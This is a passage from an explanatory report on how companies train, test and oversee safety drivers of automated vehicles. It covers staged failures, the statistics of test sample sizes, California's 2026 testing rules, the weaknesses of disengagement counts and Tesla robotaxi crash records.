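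*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted targets against having a second person check every case, and the inserted targets did not improve the detection of real ones. They might still help a reader who works alone, but they don't justify dropping the second reader.

### Staging failures for drivers

Unlike a baggage screener, who can stop the belt and look again, a driver has to respond while the car is moving. So whether staged failures are suitable for practice depends mostly on where they happen.

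On a closed track, trainers can make the car ignore a soft dummy so that the driver practises the whole response, including moving to the brake and feeling the car slow down. The trainers need low speeds, clear space and a way to stop the car themselves if the exercise goes wrong. Drivers may learn to expect failures only on the track and go back to trusting the car once training ends. Long uneventful drives before each failure would make the practice more realistic, but also more expensive.

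Long drives cost less in a simulator, which can also show a child running into the road without putting anyone in danger. The main risk is teaching drivers the wrong timing. If the simulated car normally starts braking 25 metres before an obstacle and the real one starts at 40, drivers learn to wait too long before intervening. The simulator has to match each new version of the driving software, or drivers need to know exactly where it differs.

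AVSC rules out staging real failures during a road shift, and a rough calculation supports the ban. In the late version of the hypothetical system described earlier, drivers fail to handle one failure every 200,000 miles. If the company staged a real failure in every 100-mile shift, and one in 2,000 of these exercises caused a crash, the exercises alone would cause a crash every 200,000 miles. Testing would then be no safer than before, even if the exercises made drivers perfect at catching unstaged failures.

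False images are safer than real failures, but they are still risky in traffic. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian projected onto the windscreen could be hit from behind. After several false pedestrians, the driver might hesitate when a real one appears. Hiding a real pedestrian's marker on the display wouldn't change how the car drives, but the driver would learn not to trust the display.

A safer option is to put harmless targets beside the road, such as coloured boards on some lamp posts, and ask drivers to press a button on the steering wheel when they see one. This would give drivers a reason to keep scanning, though they might start looking for boards instead of people. It also wouldn't let them practise deciding to take over, so it can't replace the track or the simulator.

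### Pay, surveillance and blame

Few of the 26 drivers in the study by Chu and colleagues said that their attention fell, and some said that it rose the longer they drove, whereas laboratory research would predict boredom. The researchers cite the short turns at the wheel, the unpredictable city traffic and the risk to the drivers themselves as reasons. But drivers may have hidden lapses or been unaware of them, since alertness can fall well before a person feels sleepy. One driver did find the job deadening in the long run and complained that staring at the car every day taught them nothing.

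Most of the drivers had few other ways to earn a living. One said that the pay wasn't very good but covered their needs, and that the insurance and housing fund made the job better than working for a ride-hailing platform. Companies commonly judged drivers by mileage, working hours and accidents. Drivers who need the job and are judged by mileage have a reason to keep driving when tired.

One driver occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing that the system might record it. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* explores the idea that filming people makes them more willing to report a rare target. If drivers react in the same way, they may take over sooner, but they may also take over unnecessarily more often.

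Blame can have the opposite effect on drivers. Eight participants said their companies would punish or even dismiss drivers for accidents. Drivers were also legally responsible for traffic violations that the system alone had caused. An employer could reimburse a fine but couldn't restore the points on a driver's licence. One driver said that anyone who took over in an accident might be blamed for helping to cause it, while anyone who didn't would have failed to do the job. Two-thirds of participants thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

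The participants said they would intervene even when it was too late to help. Chu and colleagues accept that strict rules may make drivers feel more responsible. The rules could do more harm after the drive, when a driver has to decide whether to admit a lapse that nobody else noticed.

### Stricter monitoring or a different job

The best argument for stricter monitoring is that rules and good intentions have failed without it. Google's employees fell asleep even though they knew cameras were filming them. Unlike a recording that someone might watch later, an alarm can wake a driver. It works whether the driver has dozed off or chosen to look at a phone, and people outside the car need protection in both cases.

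Those who would rather redesign the job can reply that an alarm responds only after attention has failed, and that it doesn't help a driver who watches an obstacle approach and expects the car to brake. Shorter turns, more varied work, practice at taking over, and letting drivers work with engineers on the faults they report would deal with the causes more directly. Some of the Chinese drivers enjoyed learning from engineers, and one felt satisfied when a reported problem was fixed.

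Neither advocates of real-time monitoring nor advocates of job redesign can cite a trial in which their approach reduced the number of failures that supervising drivers missed. Companies should keep real-time monitoring whatever else they change, because a sleeping driver is an immediate danger that no job design can rule out. The case for redesign is stronger when it concerns how a company responds to an alarm. Phone use may justify discipline because it is usually a choice, but a driver who reports a bad night's sleep should get other work at the same pay.

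Favaro and colleagues recommend giving tired drivers tasks away from the road. They would also let employers suspend drivers whose fatigue keeps recurring. Suspension may be necessary for safety, but it gives drivers a reason to hide fatigue unless their income is protected.

Companies should also be careful about ranking drivers by how they respond to staged hazards. Buser and colleagues found that comparing individual screeners with even modest reliability took about 100 false threats per screener, and that justifying decisions with personal consequences took more. A driver who misses one staged hazard out of five may need more practice, but that is poor evidence that the driver is worse than a colleague who caught all five.

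## Testing an interface against events that almost never happen

A company that compares interfaces rather than individual drivers can pool results from many people, so it needs to stage only one hazard for each of them. It should analyse that first hazard separately from any later ones, because a driver who has met one staged hazard starts looking out for the next. This kind of test needs far more people than most studies have used.

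### Thirty minutes of good driving, then a failure

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has a test-track procedure of this kind for Level 2 cars on sale to the public. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a trial of it with 39 drivers in a Tesla Model 3. A company could adapt the procedure for its test vehicles.

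The tester first decides which failure to stage and how much time drivers will have. In Wiggerich's test, the Tesla followed another car at 60 km/h towards a stationary crash target. The lead car swerved into the next lane when it was about 15 metres from the target. The Tesla's emergency braking might start but could not prevent the collision, so the driver had to brake or steer. A bend in the track let an attentive driver see the target at least ten seconds before reaching it.

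Wiggerich recruited people who had never used systems such as adaptive cruise control, and randomly assigned 20 to drive with Tesla's Autopilot and 19 to drive the same car by hand. A developer should recruit trained supervising drivers instead, but should keep a manual group, because if those drivers also crash, the event may simply be too hard.

The car then has to work properly long enough for drivers to come to rely on it. Participants followed the lead car for 14 laps, about half an hour, believing they were assessing a new vehicle's comfort. The target was in a tent beside the track until an experimenter, out of the driver's sight, placed it in the lane.

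Finally, the tester records when the driver noticed the hazard, when they acted, how well they handled the car, and whether it hit anything. A collision count alone can't show what to fix, because a driver who never looked at the hazard may need a gaze alarm, whereas one who looked at it and waited needs a reason to act sooner.

| | Autopilot (20 drivers) | By hand (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |
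| Lowest time to collision, average | 1.26 seconds | 3.79 seconds |
| Drivers whose time to collision fell below one second | 50% | None |
| Responses that the experimenter rated critical or dangerous | 20% | None |

To pass, a group had to have no collisions, an average minimum time to collision above one second, and no response that the experimenter rated as critical. The Autopilot group failed on collisions and ratings but passed on the average, only because of one driver whose time to collision never fell below 6.3 seconds. Without that driver, the average would have been 0.99 seconds. Wiggerich suggests using the median or the lowest quarter of drivers instead, since the average did not show that half the group came within a second of a collision.

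All the drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Those driving manually often slowed down when they first saw the target, and some changed lanes before the lead car did. Most of the Autopilot drivers waited for the car to handle the target or warn them. Wiggerich suspects they didn't want to brake early because braking would have switched the system off.

Some of the difference in time to collision may come from following distance, because Autopilot was set to its shortest and the manual drivers chose their own. The experimenter who rated the responses also sat in the car and knew who was using Autopilot. For the difference in collisions, Wiggerich reports a p-value of 0.079 from a chi-square test, which is unreliable with so few collisions. An exact test gives about 0.23, so three collisions against none is weak evidence by itself. The evidence that drivers left themselves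 less time is much stronger.

### Only the first failure is a surprise

After one failure, a driver knows that the car can fail in this way, knows that the experiment includes failures, and has practised responding. The drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg track had expected the car to act, and a second failure would have tested people who no longer expected that.

Many experiments nevertheless repeat failures to get more data from each participant. In two simulator experiments by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), with 24 and 27 participants, an event that required intervention occurred about once every three minutes, or every two miles at 40 mph. George and colleagues staged a failure in every automated drive. They varied the position of the motorcyclist in the car's path so that drivers couldn't learn where to look, but drivers could still come to expect a failure.

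*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that researchers need to repeat the same failure several times to measure how fast people typically respond and how much their responses vary. But if they repeat only a few kinds of failure, participants get practised at those. The paper's experiment used failures of widely varying urgency, measured by how soon the car would leave its lane if the driver did nothing. This makes each failure less predictable, although participants still know that failures occur.

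| | One surprise per driver | Repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often drivers who rely on the car miss a failure | How well drivers who are expecting a failure handle it |
| Results from 24 drivers | 24 | 192, if each meets eight failures |
| Suitable for comparing | Displays, alerts and ways to keep drivers attentive | Steering thresholds, pedals and handover methods |
| Main weakness | Too few misses to compare unless the groups are large | Practice makes drivers look better than they would be on the road |

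The same drivers can supply data on both surprised and practised responses if the surprise comes first and the repetitions follow. Researchers must analyse the two separately, or the many practised responses will outweigh the single surprised one, which matters most.

Participants may partly expect even a single failure. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people supervise a simulated car on five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart. In the last drive, the car silently failed to respond to a barrier in its lane. Among the 22 participants whose car had worked perfectly until then, long looks away from the road became more common by the third and fourth drives, then less common in the part of the fifth drive before the failure. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that participants knew it was the last session and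 expected something unusual. They didn't test this drop statistically, but it is a good reason not to save the failure for the final session.

They also argue that single-session tests are insufficient, because drivers' trust and monitoring change over repeated use. A company can address both problems by running several sessions and choosing at random which one contains the failure, and it can also vary when the failure occurs within that session. *How Can I Trust You?* describes an experiment with 40 drivers in which the automation failed at the beginning of the third drive for some and at the end for others. This design can help separate the effect of time at the wheel from that of the failure itself, which the Gothenburg experiment couldn't do.

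Harmless events make the failure harder to guess as well. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* paired some hazards with harmless versions that began identically, such as a pedestrian who walked towards the road at the same speed but never became a hazard. Such events also show whether a new interface makes drivers take over when they don't need to.

Drivers who work together will talk, so the company should ask them to keep the failure secret and test colleagues close together in time. Otherwise, later participants will arrive knowing what to look for.

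### Simulator, test track or public road

| Setting | Realism | Danger | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Can show busy traffic, but drivers know that nobody can get hurt | Very low, apart from nausea | High to build, low for each extra drive | Comparing interfaces in large groups |
| Closed track | Real car and real braking, but usually little traffic and a soft target | Low if speeds are moderate and staff can step in | High for every driver | Checking simulator results and practising the whole manoeuvre |
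| Public road | Complete | High, and other people have not agreed to take part | Very high, because the tester has to wait for failures | Finding out which failures occur and how often |

A simulator can reproduce a failure realistically even if it can't reproduce the danger. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers drove cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's driver assistance along a winding country road and recorded the cars' paths and warnings. They used the recordings to program a simulated car that strayed into the oncoming lane in a bend. A developer can do the same with failures from its own logs, so that drivers see the simulated car fail as the real one does.

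Track tests take a lot of staff time to get one result from each driver. Wiggerich's procedure needed two cars, three experimenters and about 35 minutes of driving per person. Testing 260 drivers this way would take more than 150 hours of driving, not counting briefings or resetting the target.

On public roads, a company can't stage failures safely and has to wait for them. A car that fails once every 2,000 miles has to drive about 118,000 miles to produce 59 failures, and one that fails once every 50,000 miles has to drive almost three million. The company's log will also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

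Physical testing costs more the rarer an event is, as Stevens, research director of the Mcity test facility, points out in *The Curse of Rarity (and How Simulators Can Help)*, a presentation on a simulator maker's website. One option in the presentation is mixed reality, in which a real car on a track responds to virtual traffic. Drivers could feel real braking forces without a real pedestrian in the road. The method would still need checking against ordinary driving, because people may treat a virtual pedestrian as part of a game.

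### How many clean trials show that misses are rare

Suppose every driver in a test catches the failure. The true miss rate could still be above zero, and the question is how high it could plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

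Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. To claim a miss rate below 5%, a company needs 59 trials without a miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Wiggerich's requirement that nobody collide comes from a code of practice for driver assistance. Under the code, if 20 out of 20 representative drivers control a situation, testers can conclude that at least 85% of all drivers could. The arithmetic is correct, but the standard is low for a test vehicle on a public road because it allows drivers to miss about one failure in seven.

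A test that allows no misses also rejects many good interfaces. If drivers really miss only 1% of failures, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 59 drivers will miss. Planning for 93 drivers and allowing one miss cuts the chance of wrongly failing the interface to 24%. The company has to choose the number of drivers before the test starts. If it adds drivers only after someone has missed, it gives the interface extra chances to pass, and the 95% figure no longer holds.

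The trials also have to be independent. If 12 drivers catch five failures each, the 60 successful trials show only that these 12 people cope well. As many as 22% of all drivers might miss such failures, and the test could by chance have included none of them.

#### RAND's estimate for whole vehicles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to vehicles. The US had 1.09 traffic fatalities per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality (3 divided by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

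Showing that one rate is lower than another takes far more driving than showing that a single rate is below a fixed limit. If the cars really had 20% fewer fatalities than human drivers, five billion miles would give only a 50% chance of showing it. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. A larger fleet would reduce the years but not the miles. Less severe events take less driving to test because they are more common. For reported crashes, which occur 190 times per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the car is no worse than human drivers.

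Kalra and Paddock call their estimates optimistic, partly because they treat the human fatality rate as exactly known. They also assume that the car stays the same, whereas developers keep changing the software under test. By staging failures, researchers can test with far less driving whether drivers respond, but they can't learn how often the car fails or whether the staged failures resemble the ones it will have next.

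### How many drivers it takes to compare two interfaces

On the Gothenburg track, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a crash rate of 28%. Suppose a new interface would halve it to 14%. The number of drivers needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two crash rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.28 and 0.14, the result is about 130 drivers per group, or 260 in all.

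Most studies have been far smaller. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that counts one failure per driver.

| Study | What it compared | Drivers per group | Chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three displays and no display | 12 | 13% |
| Matsuo and colleagues | Three kinds of spoken message | 15 | 16% |
| Wiggerich | Autopilot and manual driving | 20 and 19 | 19% |
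| Nkusi and colleagues | Cars with and without earlier takeover requests | 22 and 23 | 21% |
| Victor and colleagues | With and without a rule to hold the wheel | 46 and 30 | 33% |
| A study with enough drivers | Two interfaces | 130 | 80% |

The approximation overstates the statistical power of the smallest groups. With 12 drivers each, an exact test needs at least five crashes in one group and none in the other to reach significance. Even an interface that prevented every crash would produce such a result less than a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues gained some power by exposing each driver to six failures, but only the practice failure could have surprised them.

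Small groups are enough to detect a very large effect, like that of the detailed explanations Matsuo and colleagues tested. But few changes to a display are likely to work that well.

The required number of drivers also rises as their miss rate falls. If trained drivers miss 10% of failures with the present interface, detecting a fall to 5% takes about 430 drivers per group. A developer should estimate its own drivers' miss rate in a pilot study before deciding how many to recruit, instead of using the 28% from ordinary drivers.

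### What smaller studies and indirect measures can show

When an underpowered study finds no significant difference between two interfaces, one may still be better than the other. In Wiggerich's test, there were three collisions in 20 drives with Autopilot and none in 19 comparison drives. These results are compatible with a collision rate with Autopilot that is anywhere from slightly lower to 36 percentage points higher. Reporting that range is more useful than reporting only that the difference was not significant.

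A significant result from a small study can also mislead by exaggerating the effect. With 12 drivers per group, the observed crash rates must differ by at least 42 percentage points to reach significance. If the true difference is 14 points, any study of that size that detects it will overstate it at least threefold.

Small studies are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 30% of drivers misread a new symbol, there is a 99% chance that at least one driver in a study of 12 will do so. And if even one driver can't find the stop button, the company doesn't need statistics to know that the problem is worth fixing.

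Self-report scales can show whether drivers find an alert annoying, a display confusing or a shift tiring, and can help explain why they behaved as they did. They can't show that drivers will catch more failures, since people may feel well informed and still miss a hazard. Groups may also differ before the test begins. Nkusi and colleagues compared 22 people whose car never issued takeover requests with 23 whose car did, and found lower trust in the second group. But that group had already reported lower trust before its first full drive, and the researchers had tested the groups months apart instead of assigning people at random, so the requests may not explain the whole difference.

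The drivers who had received takeover requests also reacted significantly sooner to the silent failure, though again the groups were not randomly assigned. Their faster reactions don't show that they would have fewer collisions. One of them hit the barrier, compared with two in the other group, a difference that is no evidence either way.

Faster reactions prevent collisions only if they turn late responses into timely ones. If drivers have 2.5 seconds to respond and a new alert cuts their reaction time from 1.4 seconds to 1.1, it prevents no crashes. The average reaction time can even improve while safety gets worse. Suppose all ten drivers with the old interface respond in two seconds, while with the new one eight respond in 1.5 seconds and two don't respond at all. If the researchers average only the responses, the new interface looks half a second faster. Nkusi and colleagues avoided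 this problem by giving anyone who never intervened the longest possible reaction time.

Recording more measures also makes it more likely that researchers will find a difference by chance. With 20 unrelated measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. A company should therefore name one main measure in advance and use the others to help interpret it.

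### A protocol for comparing two interfaces

Suppose a company wants to know whether showing the planned path and stopping point on the windscreen helps supervising drivers catch silent failures. It could compare this display with its current interface as follows.

1. **The failure.** In a simulator, the test car follows a van at 40 mph. The van changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 80 metres ahead, and the ADS does not brake. Hard braking takes 23 metres, so the driver has 3.2 seconds to respond. Twenty people first meet the same event while driving by hand. If any of them crash, the company makes the event easier.
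2. **The drivers.** The company randomly assigns 260 trained supervising drivers to the two interfaces, 130 to each. It recruits about 290, because some will drop out or fall ill. Few developers employ that many, so several may have to run the trial together.
3. **The build-up.** Drivers have up to four one-hour sessions on separate days. The car behaves as it does on the road, including the minor faults that drivers already know. The failure comes at least 30 minutes into the second, third or fourth session, chosen at random. Participants consent to unexpected hazards without learning when they will occur.
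4. **Harmless events.** In every session, the van also reveals stationary cars for which the ADS brakes normally. The company counts how often drivers take over unnecessarily.
5. **The measures.** The main measure is whether the driver collides with the stationary car or with anyone else. The simulation runs on after the takeover, so that a swerve into occupied traffic counts as a miss. Cameras and sensors also record the first look at the object, the first movement towards the wheel or brake, and the lowest time to collision. The people who score the recordings don't know which interface the driver had.
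6. **The analysis.** Each driver contributes one result, from the first failure. Drivers who never respond count as misses if they collide, and nobody removes them from the averages.

If each driver's session ends after the failure, the trial takes about 780 hours of driving, or nearly 100 eight-hour days on one simulator. If the company also wants to compare how drivers steer and brake, they can stay for repeated failures.

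The company writes down the pass criterion before the first session. The new display has to produce significantly fewer misses than the old interface. If 36 of the 130 drivers miss with the old interface, no more than about 22 can miss with the new one. The new display also must not increase unnecessary takeovers beyond a set limit.

A display can meet this criterion and still not be good enough. One that halves the miss rate from 28% to 14% is clearly better than the other, but drivers still miss one failure in seven. Showing that the miss rate for this failure is below 5% would require that no more than two of the 130 drivers miss it.

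If the company can't find 260 drivers, it could use the lowest time to collision as its main measure. About 64 drivers per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The company could then claim that the new display gives drivers more margin, but not that it prevents more collisions.

Whichever measure it uses, the company should also run the simulator at a lower speed, then repeat the event at that speed on a closed track, using a soft target and about 20 drivers who were not in the simulator test. If drivers respond much later on the track than in the simulator, the simulator's miss rates are probably too low.

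## Deciding whether road testing is safe enough to continue

A good result in a simulator doesn't settle whether a company should test on public roads, because the software, the routes and the drivers keep changing. Before testing starts, the company needs an argument that its drivers can handle the failures it expects, and it should decide which results would make it stop. During testing, it should keep records that could prove the argument wrong.

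### Claims that a record could disprove

The safety case that Koopman and Osyk want developers to publish is only useful if its claims are specific enough that evidence could disprove them. For example, a developer could claim that its drivers respond in time to at least 95% of stationary objects that the car overlooks at up to 40 mph, rather than that they are "highly trained," which almost no event could disprove.

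| Claim | Evidence before testing | Record that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures are no more frequent than assumed | Simulation, closed-course tests, logs from earlier versions | Failures per mile after each software release |
| Drivers notice each type of failure and act in time | Unexpected staged failures in a simulator and on a track | Late or missing responses in the road logs |
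| Drivers can override the system from their assigned seat | Depot and track tests of every control | Slow, failed or accidental overrides |
| Drivers stay attentive until the end of a turn | Trial shifts with a driver monitoring system | Attention alerts, hour by hour |

The safety argument can become invalid even if the drivers perform as well as promised, because a new release that fails twice as often doubles the remaining risk.

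### What California requires

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated vehicles on the state's public roads. The DMV finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules are binding, and their full text is in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

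Test drivers must sit where they can drive the vehicle, watch the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. A human monitor in a passenger seat without pedals, like Tesla's in Austin, would not qualify. Drivers must have held a licence for three years with an almost clean record and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must teach them the system's limits through training behind the wheel, let them practise recovering from hazardous situations, and match the instruction to their experience and the system's maturity.

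The rules on drivers' attention are much weaker. They set no limit on hours for people who supervise ordinary cars, and they don't require breaks, a second crew member or a driver monitoring system. Test drivers of heavy lorries must follow the usual limits on lorry drivers' hours. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue, but it doesn't have to do this for a driver who sits in the car.

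California has also reworded the general duty of test drivers. The earlier version, in the California Code of Regulations section *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, required a driver who was not in physical control to actively monitor the vehicle. The 2026 version requires the ability to take over, along with either situational awareness or active monitoring. Neither version sets a test for these requirements, so a company can comply without knowing how often its drivers miss failures.

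Applicants must now submit a description of their safety case, which must address safety-relevant interactions between people and the machine. The DMV suggests only that this part may cover how the interface works, so a company could describe every symbol on its display without showing that drivers respond to any of them. The DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews the application, and those experts should ask for the results of tests with drivers.

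#### Removing the driver

Before a company can apply to test a car without a driver, it must complete 50,000 automated miles with a driver, in the conditions where the driverless car will operate. It must also report the failures, crashes and hard braking from that testing.

Crash-free mileage alone proves little about how safe an automated vehicle is. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) estimated that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco caused one crash every 30,829 miles. A driverless fleet there would have to travel 92,355 miles without causing a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as reliable. By the same method, 50,000 such miles would show only that the car causes fewer than one crash every 16,700 miles or so. When a driver is on board, the crash-free record is also partly due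 to the driver.

#### Stopping a company

The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, its hours or the area where it tests. It can also require a test driver or support staff on board. If testing poses an unreasonable risk, the DMV can suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 15 days' notice. The DMV must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. To resume testing after a suspension, the company must explain how it has dealt with the problem.

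None of these powers depends on a numerical limit. That lets the DMV respond to unforeseen dangers, but a company can't tell from the rules how many late interventions are too many, so it has to set that limit itself.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Britain

SAE J3018 is a voluntary recommended practice for road tests of prototypes that a driver oversees from inside the vehicle. It doesn't cover remote driving. AVSC's best practice for in-vehicle drivers is also voluntary.

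Britain's code of practice for automated vehicle trials restates legally binding conditions but isn't itself a statute. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator must be ready and able to take control, either in the vehicle or remotely. Under the code, companies should also prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. PAS 1884, the British Standards Institution's guide to the work of safety operators, makes recommendations that aren't binding by themselves.

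| | Binding in California | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One test driver in the driver's seat | AVSC: at least two people during early testing |
| Training | The system's limits, defensive driving, recovery from hazards | AVSC: also staged failures on a closed course |
| Controls | Driver must be able to take over immediately | British code: quick return to manual control, and no doubt about who is driving |
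| Attention | Situational awareness or active monitoring | AVSC: a driver monitoring system and no personal phones |

A company that follows only the binding rules could send one person out alone for a whole day with no camera monitoring them. Only the voluntary measures deal with fatigue and distraction. A regulator could close much of this gap by making some of these measures a condition of the permit.

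### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure

From 2016, companies testing in California had to report their disengagements every year. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, studied the first reports, from seven companies. One company had 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,240 miles. Another had 1,031 in 1,739 miles, or one every 1.7 miles. They used miles per disengagement to score how mature each system was.

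A difference that large probably reflects the software. But as a measure of supervision, the score can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose two companies each test for 20,000 miles, and each company's cars make 20 dangerous errors. The first company's drivers catch all 20, so it reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles. The second company's drivers catch ten, and the other ten go unreported because they do no harm, so it reports a disengagement every 2,000 miles. The second company appears to have the better car, although its drivers are less reliable.

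The total also combines disengagements that the system requested with those that drivers started without a request. Lv and colleagues separated the two. At the company with the most miles, the distance between system-requested disengagements grew from 1,026 miles in late 2014 to 5,749 a year later, while the distance between driver-started ones only doubled, from 3,398 to 6,878 miles. The share that depended on the driver noticing a problem therefore rose from about 23% to 46%, which the improvement in the total did not show. These shares are rough because drivers started fewer than ten disengagements a month.

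Jäger and colleagues found a similar split in later data on Waymo cars with test drivers. Disengagements due to software problems became less frequent after about six months, but those due to perception problems, such as failing to detect an object accurately, did not. The researchers didn't know which software each car was running, so they couldn't establish why. Still, a company that tracked only total disengagements could overlook the failures its drivers find hardest to notice.

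#### What has replaced the count

California dropped disengagement reports in its 2026 rules. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and acknowledges that the industry had argued for a different measure. It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, even routine ones, but the definition that Lv and colleagues quote covers only those prompted by a detected failure or a safety need. Companies may have differed over the rule in the same way, which would make their totals hard to compare.

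Each month, companies must now report every time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that the event would have ended harmlessly. This duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that some provisions applied at once and others would follow in stages. If the 120 days ran from 28 April 2026, the duty began on 26 August, so there could be only a few months of data by late 2026.

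The new reports are better suited to counting faults than to judging drivers. They include the time, place and cause of each failure, but not how late the driver acted or whether an alert sounded first. Like disengagement counts, they leave out failures that nobody noticed. It is also unclear what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, Uber had programmed the car to delay braking, and a company could argue that software working as designed has not malfunctioned.

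Companies must also report hard braking by the ADS on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 m/s while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for half a second. These reports should help identify cars that brake for objects that aren't there. They don't capture a car's failure to brake for a real object, which is the failure a supervising driver most needs to catch.

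### Crash records of supervised fleets

Crashes are harder to overlook than near misses, and companies have to report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which started with safety monitors on board, are the most closely watched example.

Jacobs counted nine Tesla robotaxi crashes from July to November 2025 in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. In February 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported five more from December and January. The total had reached 17 in federal data through mid-May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*.

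| Period covered | Total crashes reported in Austin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025 | 9 | Jacobs |
| To January 2026 | 14 | CBS News |
| To mid-May 2026 | 17 | Asianet Newsable |

In November 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reported that crashes in the latest release had grown faster than miles. But by then Tesla was also running cars without monitors, so a total for all its robotaxis no longer describes a supervised fleet. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes that belong in a separate count, because Tesla runs its Cybercabs as a fully autonomous service.

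#### What the redacted descriptions concealed

NHTSA initially withheld Tesla's crash descriptions as confidential at the company's request. The published reports showed that a car had hit a fixed object, but not what the system or the human monitor had done.

The descriptions became public in May 2026 and changed how some entries should be read. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relays TechCrunch's finding that at least two of the cars crashed while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, after a monitor asked for help, the operator sped up and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both crashes count against the robotaxi fleet even though the ADS was not driving.

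Engadget places the monitors behind the wheel, but Jacobs puts them in the passenger seat. If Jacobs is right, they would have needed a stop button that also overrides the remote operator. The depot can test this override before each shift by having a remote operator drive the car forward at walking pace while the monitor tries to stop it.

#### Nine crashes and three comparisons

Jacobs divides roughly 500,000 miles of supervised robotaxi driving by the first nine crashes, which gives one crash every 55,000 miles. For human drivers, the article gives one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. On that comparison, the supervised robotaxis crashed far more often than ordinary drivers.

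The mileage is approximate. If it is wrong by 20% in either direction, the rate is anywhere from one crash every 44,000 miles to one every 67,000. With only nine crashes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 29,000 miles or as low as one every 120,000, even if the mileage were exact.

The bigger problem is that companies report many incidents that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the two sides count different things. In April 2026, for example, a pickup truck rolled into a Tesla stopped at a stop sign. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, after which a passenger claimed to have sought medical care.

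Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tried to correct for this in *Rise of the machines*. They judged that only 22% of reported crashes involving Level 4 vehicles were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's first nine crashes, about two would be that serious, or one every 250,000 miles. With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 70,000 miles to one every two million, so we can't tell whether these cars were better or worse than human drivers.

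A different human benchmark reverses the result. Jacobs uses a national average that includes easy motorway miles. Jäger and colleagues cite a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who were involved in a crash of any kind every 15,414 miles. Against that figure, one crash every 55,000 miles looks more than three times as good. This comparison isn't reliable either, because the human drivers were in San Francisco rather than Austin and the study may have counted minor crashes differently. The nine crashes don't support a confident claim in either direction.

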